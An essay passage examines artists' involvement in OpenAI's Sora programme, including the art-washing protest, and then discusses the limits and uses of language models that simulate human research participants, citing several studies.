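Paying the artists more would not have answered the charge of art washing, and might have made them look more like hired promoters. They needed the freedom to publish failures and criticism as well as their best videos. Accounts differ on how much they had. The protesters said OpenAI had to approve every output, while the artist in Domus said he could publish what he liked if he respected intellectual property, and had no duty to promote the company. An approval rule for an unreleased tool could also have been a precaution against misuse.

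OpenAI used artists' participation in its publicity. In March 2024, its *Sora* (2024) presented praise from several of them, including the director Paul Trillo. When the protest began, the company replied that hundreds of artists had "shaped Sora's development". That may well have been true, but OpenAI was using the participation of artists who had said nothing to defend itself against those who objected.

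The artists' documented influence was over details. They explained that a visible watermark interfered with their work, and OpenAI let paying users download videos without one, while keeping hidden data about the videos' origin. They also persuaded OpenAI that a storytelling tool needed looser limits on some sensitive subjects. There is no sign that they could have delayed the launch or changed what Sora was for.

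OpenAI released Sora to the public about two weeks after the protest. The protesters had given up their own access, which the artist in Domus thought was a small sacrifice after months of using it. That is a fair comment, but they may have needed those months to learn what the programme was for. OpenAI closed the product on 26 April 2026, according to a notice on its *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* attributes this to OpenAI cutting side projects that used too much computing power, so the closure can't be credited to the protest.

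### Simulated participants

A company could avoid both unpaid work by artists and letters of complaint by asking a language model to answer as artists would. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), William Agnew and colleagues reviewed proposals of this kind, which were meant to save money and collect more diverse data. They argue that replacing people with models conflicts with the reasons for involving people, which include representing, including and understanding them.

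Simulations of people can be fairly accurate. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80 answers out of 100, the model would match about 68.

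Results are worse when the model is given only a label such as "blind woman". Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people in *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups*. The models' answers were often closer to what outsiders imagine a group thinks than to what its members said, and they varied less than people's answers. Both studies used older models, and current ones may do better.

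Even if the simulation were perfect, the main objection would remain, because the office could learn what claimants think without giving them any power over what it does next. A simulated claimant will never lose her benefits, so she has nothing at stake in the answer. She can't come back in six months to check whether the office kept its promise, resign from the panel or call a journalist.

Simulation can also bring back the problem of unfair terms. A company might pay someone $40 for a two-hour interview, then put thousands of questions to her simulation on subjects she never agreed to discuss. She would have a good claim to a continuing share and to a veto over new uses. Refusing to take part would also carry much less weight, because the company could build a simulated stand-in for anyone who said no.

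Simulated people are still useful for work that real participants would be glad to avoid. A team could use them to find confusing questions before a workshop, or to produce some of the insults that red-teamers would otherwise have to draw out of a chatbot. It could spend the money it saves on more hours with real participants. When it publishes, it should say which answers came from a model, and shouldn't describe a trial run on simulated residents as a consultation.
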